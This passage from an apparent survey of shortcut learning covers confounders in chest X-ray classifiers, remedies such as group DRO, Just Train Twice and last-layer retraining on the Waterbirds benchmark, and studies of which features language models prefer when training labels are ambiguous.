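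A token is an easy feature to learn because it is bright, has a fixed shape and appears in roughly the same place, while pneumonia is often a faint cloudiness that varies in position and extent. Zech and colleagues also shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes fine detail from the lungs but leaves a large token visible.

Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 percent certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression can leave traces throughout an image.

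Such traces can also distinguish groups of patients within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network told apart portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 percent in the wards and 32.8 percent in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a similar finding for hip fractures, that the model of scanner strongly predicts the label.

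### Testing at other hospitals

Testing a classifier at an outside hospital can expose a shortcut that testing at the original hospital would miss, because the outside hospital usually has different markers and scanners. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested COVID-19 classifiers this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They followed a common practice for building training sets, taking positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from NIH. Confounding was complete because any consistent difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly.

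On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differing label definitions probably didn't cause it. Networks trained on positive and negative images from more similar sources, all in one region of Spain, also did well on X-rays from those sources and badly on others.

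A network that relies on a shortcut can still do well at an outside hospital if the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so either could help them predict correctly in both. Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), are a clearer example. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for this diagnosis. A network that relied on drains might do well at hospitals everywhere, but Zech and colleagues warn that it could miss new patients in an emergency department, who don't have a drain yet. A tester has to score untreated patients separately to expose this shortcut.

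Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone uses a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for differences in image sharpness and contrast. These detectors could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

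### Heat maps and edited images

Many heat maps measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They can reveal a visible object such as a marker, but an expert has to look through many of them. They also show where a network gets its information without showing what the information is. If the map lights up over the lungs, the network may be responding to pneumonia or to the texture that one scanner leaves there. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites a more basic problem, which is that some maps barely change when researchers replace a network's weights with random ones. Those maps may reflect edges in the image more than anything the network has learned.

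Editing an image gives more direct evidence, because the tester changes one property and sees how the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of the negative ones lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

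RoentMod makes larger edits. It takes an X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "left upper lobe mass", and generates an image of the same patient with that finding added. Cooke and colleagues built it from two existing image generators without further training. They applied eight prompts to 100 real X-rays, and two radiology readers checked the 800 results and judged 93 percent realistic. For six of the eight findings, the edit succeeded in 89 to 99 percent of cases. The researchers dropped the other two.

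Cooke and colleagues then tested four published classifiers, each of which scores an X-ray for several diseases. Adding one disease to a normal X-ray also raised the scores for the others. A lung mass, for example, raised Ark+'s scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points, even though Ark+ relied on such shortcuts less than the other three classifiers. They conclude that the classifiers partly recognise patients who are generally ill. The shortcut here is another disease instead of a hospital, but it comes from the same kind of correlation in the training data.

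The edits sometimes changed more than one thing, though. An enlarged heart also appeared in 92 percent of the images with added fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50 percent of the images with most other added findings. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. The editor may also leave traces that people can't see. Two of the classifiers tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the prompt had been, which could be a shortcut or a reaction to such a trace. The readers saw no unedited images for comparison, so the 93 percent figure may be too high.

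Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC for pneumonia with that of an existing classifier trained only on real NIH images.

| Test images | Real images only | Real and edited images |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| MIMIC (Boston) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| CheXpert (California) | 0.54 | 0.57 |

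The gain was smaller on X-rays from outside NIH, and on those from Boston and California the new classifier was still only slightly better than guessing. Because each edited image had one added finding, the classifier also learned a new wrong rule: when one disease was present, it tended to score the others too low.

### Separating the disease from the confounder

A designer who knows the confounder and has labels for it can try to train the network not to use it in its predictions. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several ways to do this on three tasks.

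| Task | Confounder |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) on chest X-rays | Patient's sex |
| Deposits under the retina (drusen) on eye scans | An artificial filter that imitates scanner noise |

Researchers selected training images so that the confounder matched the label 95 percent of the time. In the hardest test, it matched only 5 percent of the time.

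Müller and Berens used networks that reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting the confounder. Disentanglement means training the two pairs to be statistically independent. They tried three penalties for dependence, based on distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also tried adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second classifier can recover the confounder from its representation. The simplest method, rebalancing, shows the network rare combinations of label and confounder more often.

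The third column of the next table shows how often a simple classifier recovered the patient's sex from the X-ray network's disease numbers, where 50 percent is chance. For adversarial training, the classifier used the network's single shared representation instead.

| Method | X-rays, reversed test (AUC) | Sex recovered | X-ray training time (minutes) | Eye scans, reversed test (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
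| No correction | 0.46 | 85% | 6 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 2 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 19 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 14 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 3 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 52 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 5 | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement on the X-rays came from rebalancing. Adding distance correlation made the disease numbers much less informative about sex but barely changed the AUC. On the eye scans, combining the two was clearly better than rebalancing alone. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing, but it took far longer to train. On the digits, it took more than eight hours, compared with three minutes for the combination.

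Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. Judging from their formula, a simpler reason may be that MMD compares the overall distribution of the disease numbers with that of the confounder numbers, and two quantities can have matching distributions without being independent. MMD would be about zero even if one pair of numbers were an exact copy of the other. With MMD and rebalancing together, the numbers meant for the digit revealed the stroke thickness 98 percent of the time.

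The benchmark favours these methods because it has one known confounder, which is labelled on every image. Like reweighting and last-layer retraining, they fail when confounding is complete. If every patient with fluid around the lungs were male and every other patient female, the labels for sex and fluid would match exactly, so removing all information about sex would also remove all information about fluid.

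### When age and sex belong to the target

Sex is a confounder in this benchmark because Müller and Berens chose to treat it as one. In other tasks it is part of the intended rule. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (2025) concerns severe thickening of the heart's left ventricle. The clinical thresholds for this condition depend on age and sex, so two patients with the same measurements can need different labels. Radiologists also consider age and sex when they interpret ordinary chest X-rays, as *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) points out.

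Networks can get this information from the image itself. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports almost perfect recognition of sex, with heat maps that highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. But a network can encode an attribute without using it to make a diagnosis. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues therefore varied how strongly classifiers for pleural effusion encoded age. They added an output that predicted age and either rewarded or penalised the network for encoding the information used in that prediction. Then they checked whether error rates varied more with age in the networks that encoded age more strongly.

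The relationship was weak but statistically significant in the original data, where patients with effusion were about three years older on average. It became much stronger when the researchers widened the age gap to 11 years, and disappeared when they balanced the ages. How strongly a network encoded age was a poor guide by itself to how much its error rates changed with age. Among networks that could predict age about equally well, error rates changed by about 1.6 percent per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by about 47 percent in those trained on data with the wider gap.

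Brown and colleagues count a model's use of age as shortcut learning only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user has to decide how much improvement is considerable, which depends on what the model is for.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed the directions that encode age and sex from the features of three image models, which lowered the AUC for an enlarged heart or pleural effusion by 0.013 to 0.026. The models might have been using age and sex to guess who was ill, or the disease might change an image in some of the same ways that ageing does. To try to separate these explanations, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with one who didn't, of the same sex and within two years of the same age, so that neither attribute could predict the label. If the disease and ageing look alike, removing the directions should still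 lower the AUC for these matched patients. The removal no longer had a measurable effect, so Sharma calls the models' original reliance on age and sex a shortcut.

The experiment shows where the extra accuracy came from, but whether using age counts as a "shortcut" depends on what the designer wants. If older people are also more likely to have an enlarged heart where the model will be used, a designer who wants the best estimate of each patient's risk would want the model to use age, while one who wants to know only whether the heart looks enlarged would not. Both designers could train on the same images and labels.

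If a classifier only had to decide which X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH a radiologist should read first, knowing the hospital would help, because Mount Sinai's patients were more often ill. That difference between the two hospitals would be no use for X-rays from Indiana.

Bell and Wang found that researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Of the 287 papers they reviewed, 44 percent used the term for correlations that fail on new data, 36 percent for those irrelevant to the task, 28 percent for harmful ones, and 18 percent for those a person wouldn't use. Some papers gave more than one reason, and only 4 percent used a causal definition. These standards can conflict. A chest drain may predict pneumothorax at every hospital, so the correlation isn't spurious by the first standard, but a classifier that relies on it could harm a patient whose lung has just collapsed and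 who has no drain yet.

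## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which researchers added a confounder, the background, and recorded it for every image. By contrast, researchers who study hospital images rarely know every confounder, because a scanner can leave traces all over an X-ray. Waterbirds has become a standard test of methods for reducing a network's reliance on a known spurious feature.

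Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenery from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The background is either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95 percent of the birds of each type have the matching background.

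| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

The accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which measured them on new images. Most Waterbirds experiments use ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

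In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. Researchers usually average the four groups' accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the training set. For the network in the table, this average is 97.3 percent. Waterbirds on land have so little weight that a network could get all of them wrong and still score 98.8 percent. If the backgrounds were evenly split and the mix of birds stayed the same, the network in the table would get only about 86 percent right.

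Low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned the correlation in its training data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of the data and tested each network on both ordinary composite images and birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, with scenery | Worst group, on grey |
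|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the last row did about as badly on the composite images as the one trained on the usual data, even though it never saw any scenery in this training and so couldn't have learned the correlation there. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently confuse a network too. The first three rows are better evidence of a shortcut, because those networks all trained on images with scenery, and their accuracy fell as the background matched the bird more often in training.

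### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the images, and 56 waterbirds on land contribute little to that average. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which instead looks for the network that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, starting at one quarter. At each step it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the four weights so they add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step on that example, scaled by the group's new weight. If η is 0.01 and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for the other groups, then 100 updates for each group raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 25 to 69 percent.

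Minimising the largest group loss has little effect once a network has memorised its training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried to keep the network from fitting every image, either by penalising large weights 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping training after a single pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for both training images and new ones.

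| Setting | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

When a network can't fit everything, it gets the lowest average loss by fitting the large groups well and the small ones poorly. Both restrictions therefore made ordinary training much worse for the smallest group, but they helped group DRO.

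Small groups are also easier to memorise, so their training loss understates their loss on new images. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6 to 90.5 percent. A wider search over training settings reached 91.4 percent, with an average accuracy of 93.5 percent. Drawing training images from each group equally often gave 88.0 percent on the worst group, so most of the gain over ordinary training didn't require the changing weights.

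Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to identify the spurious feature and record it. The labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. When the researchers replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

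### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group labels for the training images. It first trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes and collects the training images it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each of those images repeated many times. If the first network has mainly learned the background, most of its mistakes should be birds on the wrong background.

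JTT reached 86.7 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 72.6 percent for ordinary training in the same study. But Liu and colleagues chose the number of passes and the number of repeats by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 percent. A tenth of the validation set, 119 images, was enough to choose settings that reached 86.9 percent, while a twentieth gave 76.0 percent.

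The first network's mistakes are a test of the assumption that networks learn spurious features first. Liu and colleagues report what share of the mistakes came from each group, which gives the approximate number from each.

| Group | Mistakes in the first round | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 of 56 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 69 of 184 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 of 1,057 | 13% |
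| Landbirds on land | 4 of 3,498 | 0.1% |

A network that used only the background would have missed every image in the first two rows and none in the last two. The first network recognised most of the landbirds on water, and more than half of its mistakes were on images of waterbirds on water, where the background matched the bird. Liu and colleagues suggest that it also favours the answer "landbird", because only 23 percent of the training images show waterbirds.

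JTT therefore corrects two imbalances at once. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the repeated set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 percent. When they replaced each repeated image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86 percent), so the proportions of the groups mattered more than the particular images. If each misclassified image appeared 100 times in the second round of training, the background would match the bird in about 61 percent of the images instead of 95 percent. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with Boolean features, a shortcut that weak hardly slowed the learning of the core feature.

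Group DRO's results after one pass of training give stronger support for the assumption. The network trained in the ordinary way averaged 93.8 percent accuracy on new images but got only 6.7 percent of waterbirds on land right. To reach that average, it must have recognised at least 77 percent of waterbirds on water, even if it got every landbird right. Its accuracy on waterbirds was therefore at least 70 percentage points higher on water than on land.

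Networks don't always learn spurious features first, though, as Qiu and colleagues' staircase experiments showed. JTT also worked well when its first round lasted 40 to 60 passes, but less well outside that range. A network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions, which leaves no mistakes for JTT to collect.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) starts from the idea that an ordinary network may have learned to recognise the birds well but gives the background too much weight in its final decision. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the usual way and discarded its last layer. They passed a new set of images, with equal numbers from each group, through the remaining layers and used the resulting features to train a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They repeated this last step ten times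 with different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from half of the validation set while choosing the strength of the penalty, and from the whole set for the final version. The table compares the methods using figures they collected.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% |
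| Just Train Twice | validation images, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary training on equal-sized groups | training and validation images | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | validation images, to choose settings and train the last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Training on equal-sized groups means discarding most of the data. The smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so a balanced set can have at most 224, less than 5 percent of the original. Training on the balanced set still worked almost as well as group DRO. The three main remedies all lowered average accuracy by about four or five points, because the background is a useful clue in data where it matches the bird 95 percent of the time.

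The test on grey backgrounds supports DFR's assumption that the core features are already in the representation. Networks trained on the confounded images recognised birds on grey almost as well as networks trained only on birds on grey. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a composite image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore makes a mistake when the background favours the wrong class and contributes more to the score than the bird does. A new last layer can change how much each contributes.

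However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from random weights on "Dominoes", images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder-to-classify picture in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a network given a new last layer could classify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone.

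Other researchers have found limits to this. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from every layer and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This improvement suggests that some core features had not reached the last layer.

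*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a "neuron spurious score", which measures how much an individual neuron depends on spurious features. It applies the score to convolutional networks and to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Core and spurious features were only partly separate, and the degree of separation varied with the architecture. The paper concludes that the assumptions behind existing remedies are "incomplete".

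DFR can still work when some neurons mix bird and background features. Suppose one neuron outputs the bird's value plus the background's value, and another outputs the background's value alone. The last layer can subtract the second output from the first to recover the bird's value. If the first neuron is the only one, no choice of weight can separate the two values. A high spurious score for a single neuron therefore doesn't show whether DFR will work, since that depends on what the last layer can compute from all the neurons together.

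### Tests with very few exceptions

In 2026 Delzer and Bender tested several remedies on other image sets, with much less data. For most of these sets they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images from each minority group. All the networks started from random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of their nine tests. The two methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

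| Label and confounder | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of its background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling face; strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Growth stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

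DFR barely helped in the first row and slightly hurt in the third. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had already seen, and in most cases it classified all of them correctly before retraining. The loss was therefore close to zero and the weights hardly moved. They chose this set-up so that every method would have the same data, but it put DFR at a disadvantage, since Kirichenko and colleagues recommend images held back from the original training. DFR worked well on the follicle data, where the smallest training group had 93 images and the network classified only 81.6 percent of the balanced set correctly before retraining.

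Group DRO had a similar problem. Delzer and Bender applied it only after the networks had finished ordinary training, so the losses it was supposed to reduce were often already tiny.

Having only two validation images per minority group also made it hard to choose the best version of each network, because accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A network that is right on 60 percent of a group has a 36 percent chance of scoring 100 percent.

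The researchers also tried to obtain group labels automatically by clustering heat maps of the network's decisions. This worked reliably only for the squares. On the hair-colour task, the method tended to group the faces by background colour instead of gender, so group DRO and DFR would have received labels for the wrong feature.

The counterfactual method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, was the most consistent. It edits each image until the network changes its answer, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. For example, if a stronger watermark makes the network answer "smiling" for a face that isn't smiling, the edited face becomes a new training example of "not smiling". The method needs no group labels, but in these experiments the teacher was a network trained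 on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. This teacher gave the method information about the core feature that the other methods didn't have.

A method that does well on Waterbirds may do poorly on other benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published scores and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Waterbirds results are also hard to interpret for models that never trained on it. *SpurLens* (2025) asked language models that accept images whether each picture contained a waterbird, and every model did noticeably worse when the background was misleading. But the composite pictures look artificial, which might account for some of the errors.

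### Removing examples by what the network memorises

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, reduce the training set instead of changing how the final network learns. They first train a deliberately biased network. After each pass, they give more weight to the images it already classifies easily, which usually have a matching background. They then train a second network with the first one's predictions added to its own, so that it has to learn what the background doesn't explain.

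Each image gets a score from each network, which is the network's loss on that image averaged over training. The score takes little compute to calculate, and a high score is a sign that the network can fit the image only by memorising it. Images with a high score from the biased network probably have a misleading background, so the method selects these first. It then fills any remaining places using the second network's score, which estimates how hard the bird itself is to recognise.

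An ordinary network trained on the selected tenth of Waterbirds, about 480 images, reached 91.9 percent accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training on all the images, with both types of bird weighted equally, reached 81.2 percent. That baseline is well above the 60.0 percent that Sagawa and colleagues first reported, so a remedy's apparent benefit depends a lot on which version of ordinary training it is compared with.

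Choosing a tenth of the images at random gave 62.2 percent, while a random tenth balanced by group gave 92.7 percent, slightly better than the new method. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from finding the minority images. Keeping the images with the largest errors early in training gave 88.1 percent on Waterbirds, which suggests that the two separate scores add only a little there. They mattered much more on coloured digits, where the new method reached 83.4 percent and keeping the images with the largest errors gave 52.7 percent.

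The choice of images within each group can also matter. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared subsets of Waterbirds with the same mix of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 52.2 percent when the subset was made up of difficult images and 64.0 percent when it was made up of easy ones.

Fazla and Hashemi list their method as needing no group labels in either the training or the validation set. It relies instead on the assumption that the network learns the spurious feature faster. They prove this for a simplified model in the neural tangent kernel limit, provided that

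β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of images on which the spurious feature matches the label. For Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird. When they measured a network's response to the birds and backgrounds separately during training, the response to the backgrounds did settle much sooner.

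### What the labels leave open

A designer who wanted to sort the photographs by scenery could have produced the same training set. The labels "waterbird" and "landbird" would then mean water and land, and 240 of the 4,795 labels would be wrong. This designer would want the network to ignore those 240 exceptions, while Sagawa and colleagues want it to learn from them. Just Train Twice would repeat many of the exceptions whichever rule the designer intended.

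If the labels were meant to describe the scenery, the 240 exceptions would be labelling mistakes, and it would be a strange coincidence for those mistakes to follow the type of bird so exactly. The labels therefore favour the bird as the intended feature. But the training loss doesn't measure how unlikely that coincidence is. A network that uses the scenery and memorises the 240 exceptions can reach zero loss, just like one that recognises every bird.

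Each remedy therefore adds information that the labels lack. Group DRO uses a record of each training image's background, and DFR uses a balanced set of images. Just Train Twice uses group labels to choose its settings, and the counterfactual method relies on a teacher's judgement. Fazla and Hashemi's selection uses no such labels, but it treats whatever the network learns fastest as unwanted. If the intended feature were easier to learn, as scenery would be for the other designer, the method would keep the wrong images. Building a known invariance into the network adds information through the architecture.

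### Training without any minority examples

If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, two of the four groups are empty. Group DRO then minimises the larger of the two remaining losses, and a network that uses only the background can bring both to zero. The first round of Just Train Twice may still misclassify some images, but the background matches the bird in all of them, so repeating them doesn't help.

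The network may still represent the core feature, in this case the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues' network, trained on such data, classified only 38.4 percent of the worst group correctly with scenery behind the birds, but 94.0 percent on a grey background. They also trained networks from scratch on Dominoes, in which each image has a digit in the top half and the object to be classified in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. The car and truck photographs were the hardest to learn, and the network had apparently learned too little about them for a new last layer to classify them well.

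Even the successful cases needed a balanced set of images in which the bird and background sometimes didn't match. These images can be collected later, so DFR can work even if the original training set has no minority examples. Delzer and Bender list DFR among the methods that fail when minority groups are empty, which is correct if no more data are available.

Another option is to create the missing examples. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes filling the empty group, malignant lesions with patches, by adding patches to 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. The counterfactual method can do the same for training data, since its edits create combinations that the original images lack. In both cases, a person or a trained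 teacher must determine what the edit leaves unchanged in order to label the new images. The original labels don't establish, for example, that a malignant lesion is still malignant after a patch is pasted beside it.

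## Language models trained on two features that always agree

When two rules fit every training label, a network's answers on new inputs show which rule it tends to learn. Researchers have built ambiguous training sets of text to measure this tendency.

### Four strings and three rules

For one task, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used only four training examples:

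- aaaaaaaaa → a
- aaaabaaaa → b
- bbbbbbbbb → b
- bbbbabbbb → a

They considered two rules that the networks might learn. The hierarchical rule treats the string as nested pairs of matching symbols and outputs the symbol at the centre. The linear rule outputs the fifth symbol, wherever the centre is. To find out which rule a network had learned, they tested it on strings of the same form but different lengths. They trained each architecture 100 times from different starting weights and counted the runs that followed the same rule on every test string.

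Convolutional networks followed the linear rule in all 100 runs. Transformers followed the hierarchical rule in 69 runs and the linear rule in none. LSTMs rarely followed either rule perfectly. The result suggested that transformers have a built-in bias toward nested structure, which would help them learn grammar.

Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed that the four examples also fit a third rule, outputting the symbol that occurs least often in the string. In the original test strings, the middle symbol was also always the rarest, so the test had the same confounder as the training data. They added strings in which the rarest symbol is off-centre.

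| String | Used in | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol | Rarest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa | training | b | b | b |
| aabaa | both tests | b | a | b |
| abaaa | new test only | a | a | b |

On the new test, 79 of 100 transformers followed the counting rule on every string, and none followed the hierarchical rule. Most convolutional networks still followed the linear rule.

The counting rule ignores order, so for strings of a fixed length it is a symmetric Boolean function. It is nearly the opposite of majority, and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn majority reliably. Copying the fifth symbol has a lower degree, but Abbe and colleagues' minimum-degree rule doesn't directly apply because it compares functions on a fixed number of bits, and the new test strings were all shorter than the training strings.

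The transformers still mostly counted when trained on richer data. All 100 did so after training on 40 strings of 3 to 11 symbols, and 70 did when Wilson and Frank added brackets to show the nesting, as in [b[a[b]a]b]. The brackets led 74 of the convolutional networks to output the middle symbol, but these networks may not have learned anything about nesting. The middle symbol is the only one directly between an opening and a closing bracket, so a network can find it from the brackets on either side.

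Wilson and Frank also warn that the way a researcher withholds data can mislead a network. In one experiment, networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into a robot's movements. The training set left out every command in which "twice" or "thrice" applied to "jump". The networks got most of the withheld commands right, but they did worse on commands containing "jump twice" than on ones like "jump opposite right twice", which seem harder. Wilson and Frank suspect that the networks were reacting to an unfamiliar word pair, because "jump twice" and "jump thrice" were the only permitted pairs that never appeared in training. A network can therefore fail on a withheld input even if it would otherwise have learned the intended rule.

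### Features that pretraining supplies

These networks started from random weights. A modern language model is first pretrained on a huge amount of text, then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller set of examples. By the time fine-tuning begins, the model's internal values already carry information about language, tone, topic and grammar. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to build features from nothing, and largely selects among existing ones.

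Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, set out to explain why pretrained models often rely on crude cues after fine-tuning, even though simple classifiers can recover detailed grammatical features from the same models beforehand. They propose that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. When two features always agree in the fine-tuning data, the evidence for both is the same, so the model should use the one that is easier to extract. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) similarly reports that networks without pretraining favoured whichever feature was easier to decode before training began, sometimes even when the other feature predicted the label better.

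More pretraining can change which feature a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sentences in which a grammatical property and a surface cue, such as whether "the" came before "a", both matched the label. The paper concludes that models can learn from pretraining to prefer the grammatical property, but that this takes a lot of data.

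A large model can still pick up accidental cues during fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes several in the examples used to fine-tune the Tülu 3 language models. For instance, the models learned to leave out their usual introductory sentence when a request for code contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, relied on such cues most consistently, but the 70 and 405 billion parameter versions learned them too.

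### A strength for each feature

Later experiments measured how strongly a language model favours each of 37 text features. Each feature had two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and truthful or false. To compare the first two, for example, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on two of the four possible combinations and tested it on the other two.

| | Code | Prose |
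|---|---|---|
| Spanish | trained to answer X | test |
| English | test | trained to answer Y |

The model sorted the test passages by language. It tended to answer X for Spanish prose and Y for English code.

The researchers measured this preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Suppose the model gives X a probability of 99 percent for Spanish prose and Y a probability of 90 percent for English code. The log-odds in favour of language are then ln(99/1) = 4.6 and ln(90/10) = 2.2. Their average, 3.4, measures how strongly the model favours language over code. Averaging cancels any general leaning towards X, which would raise the first figure and lower the second by the same amount.

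The researchers then looked for a single number for each feature, its strength, so that for every pair of features

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

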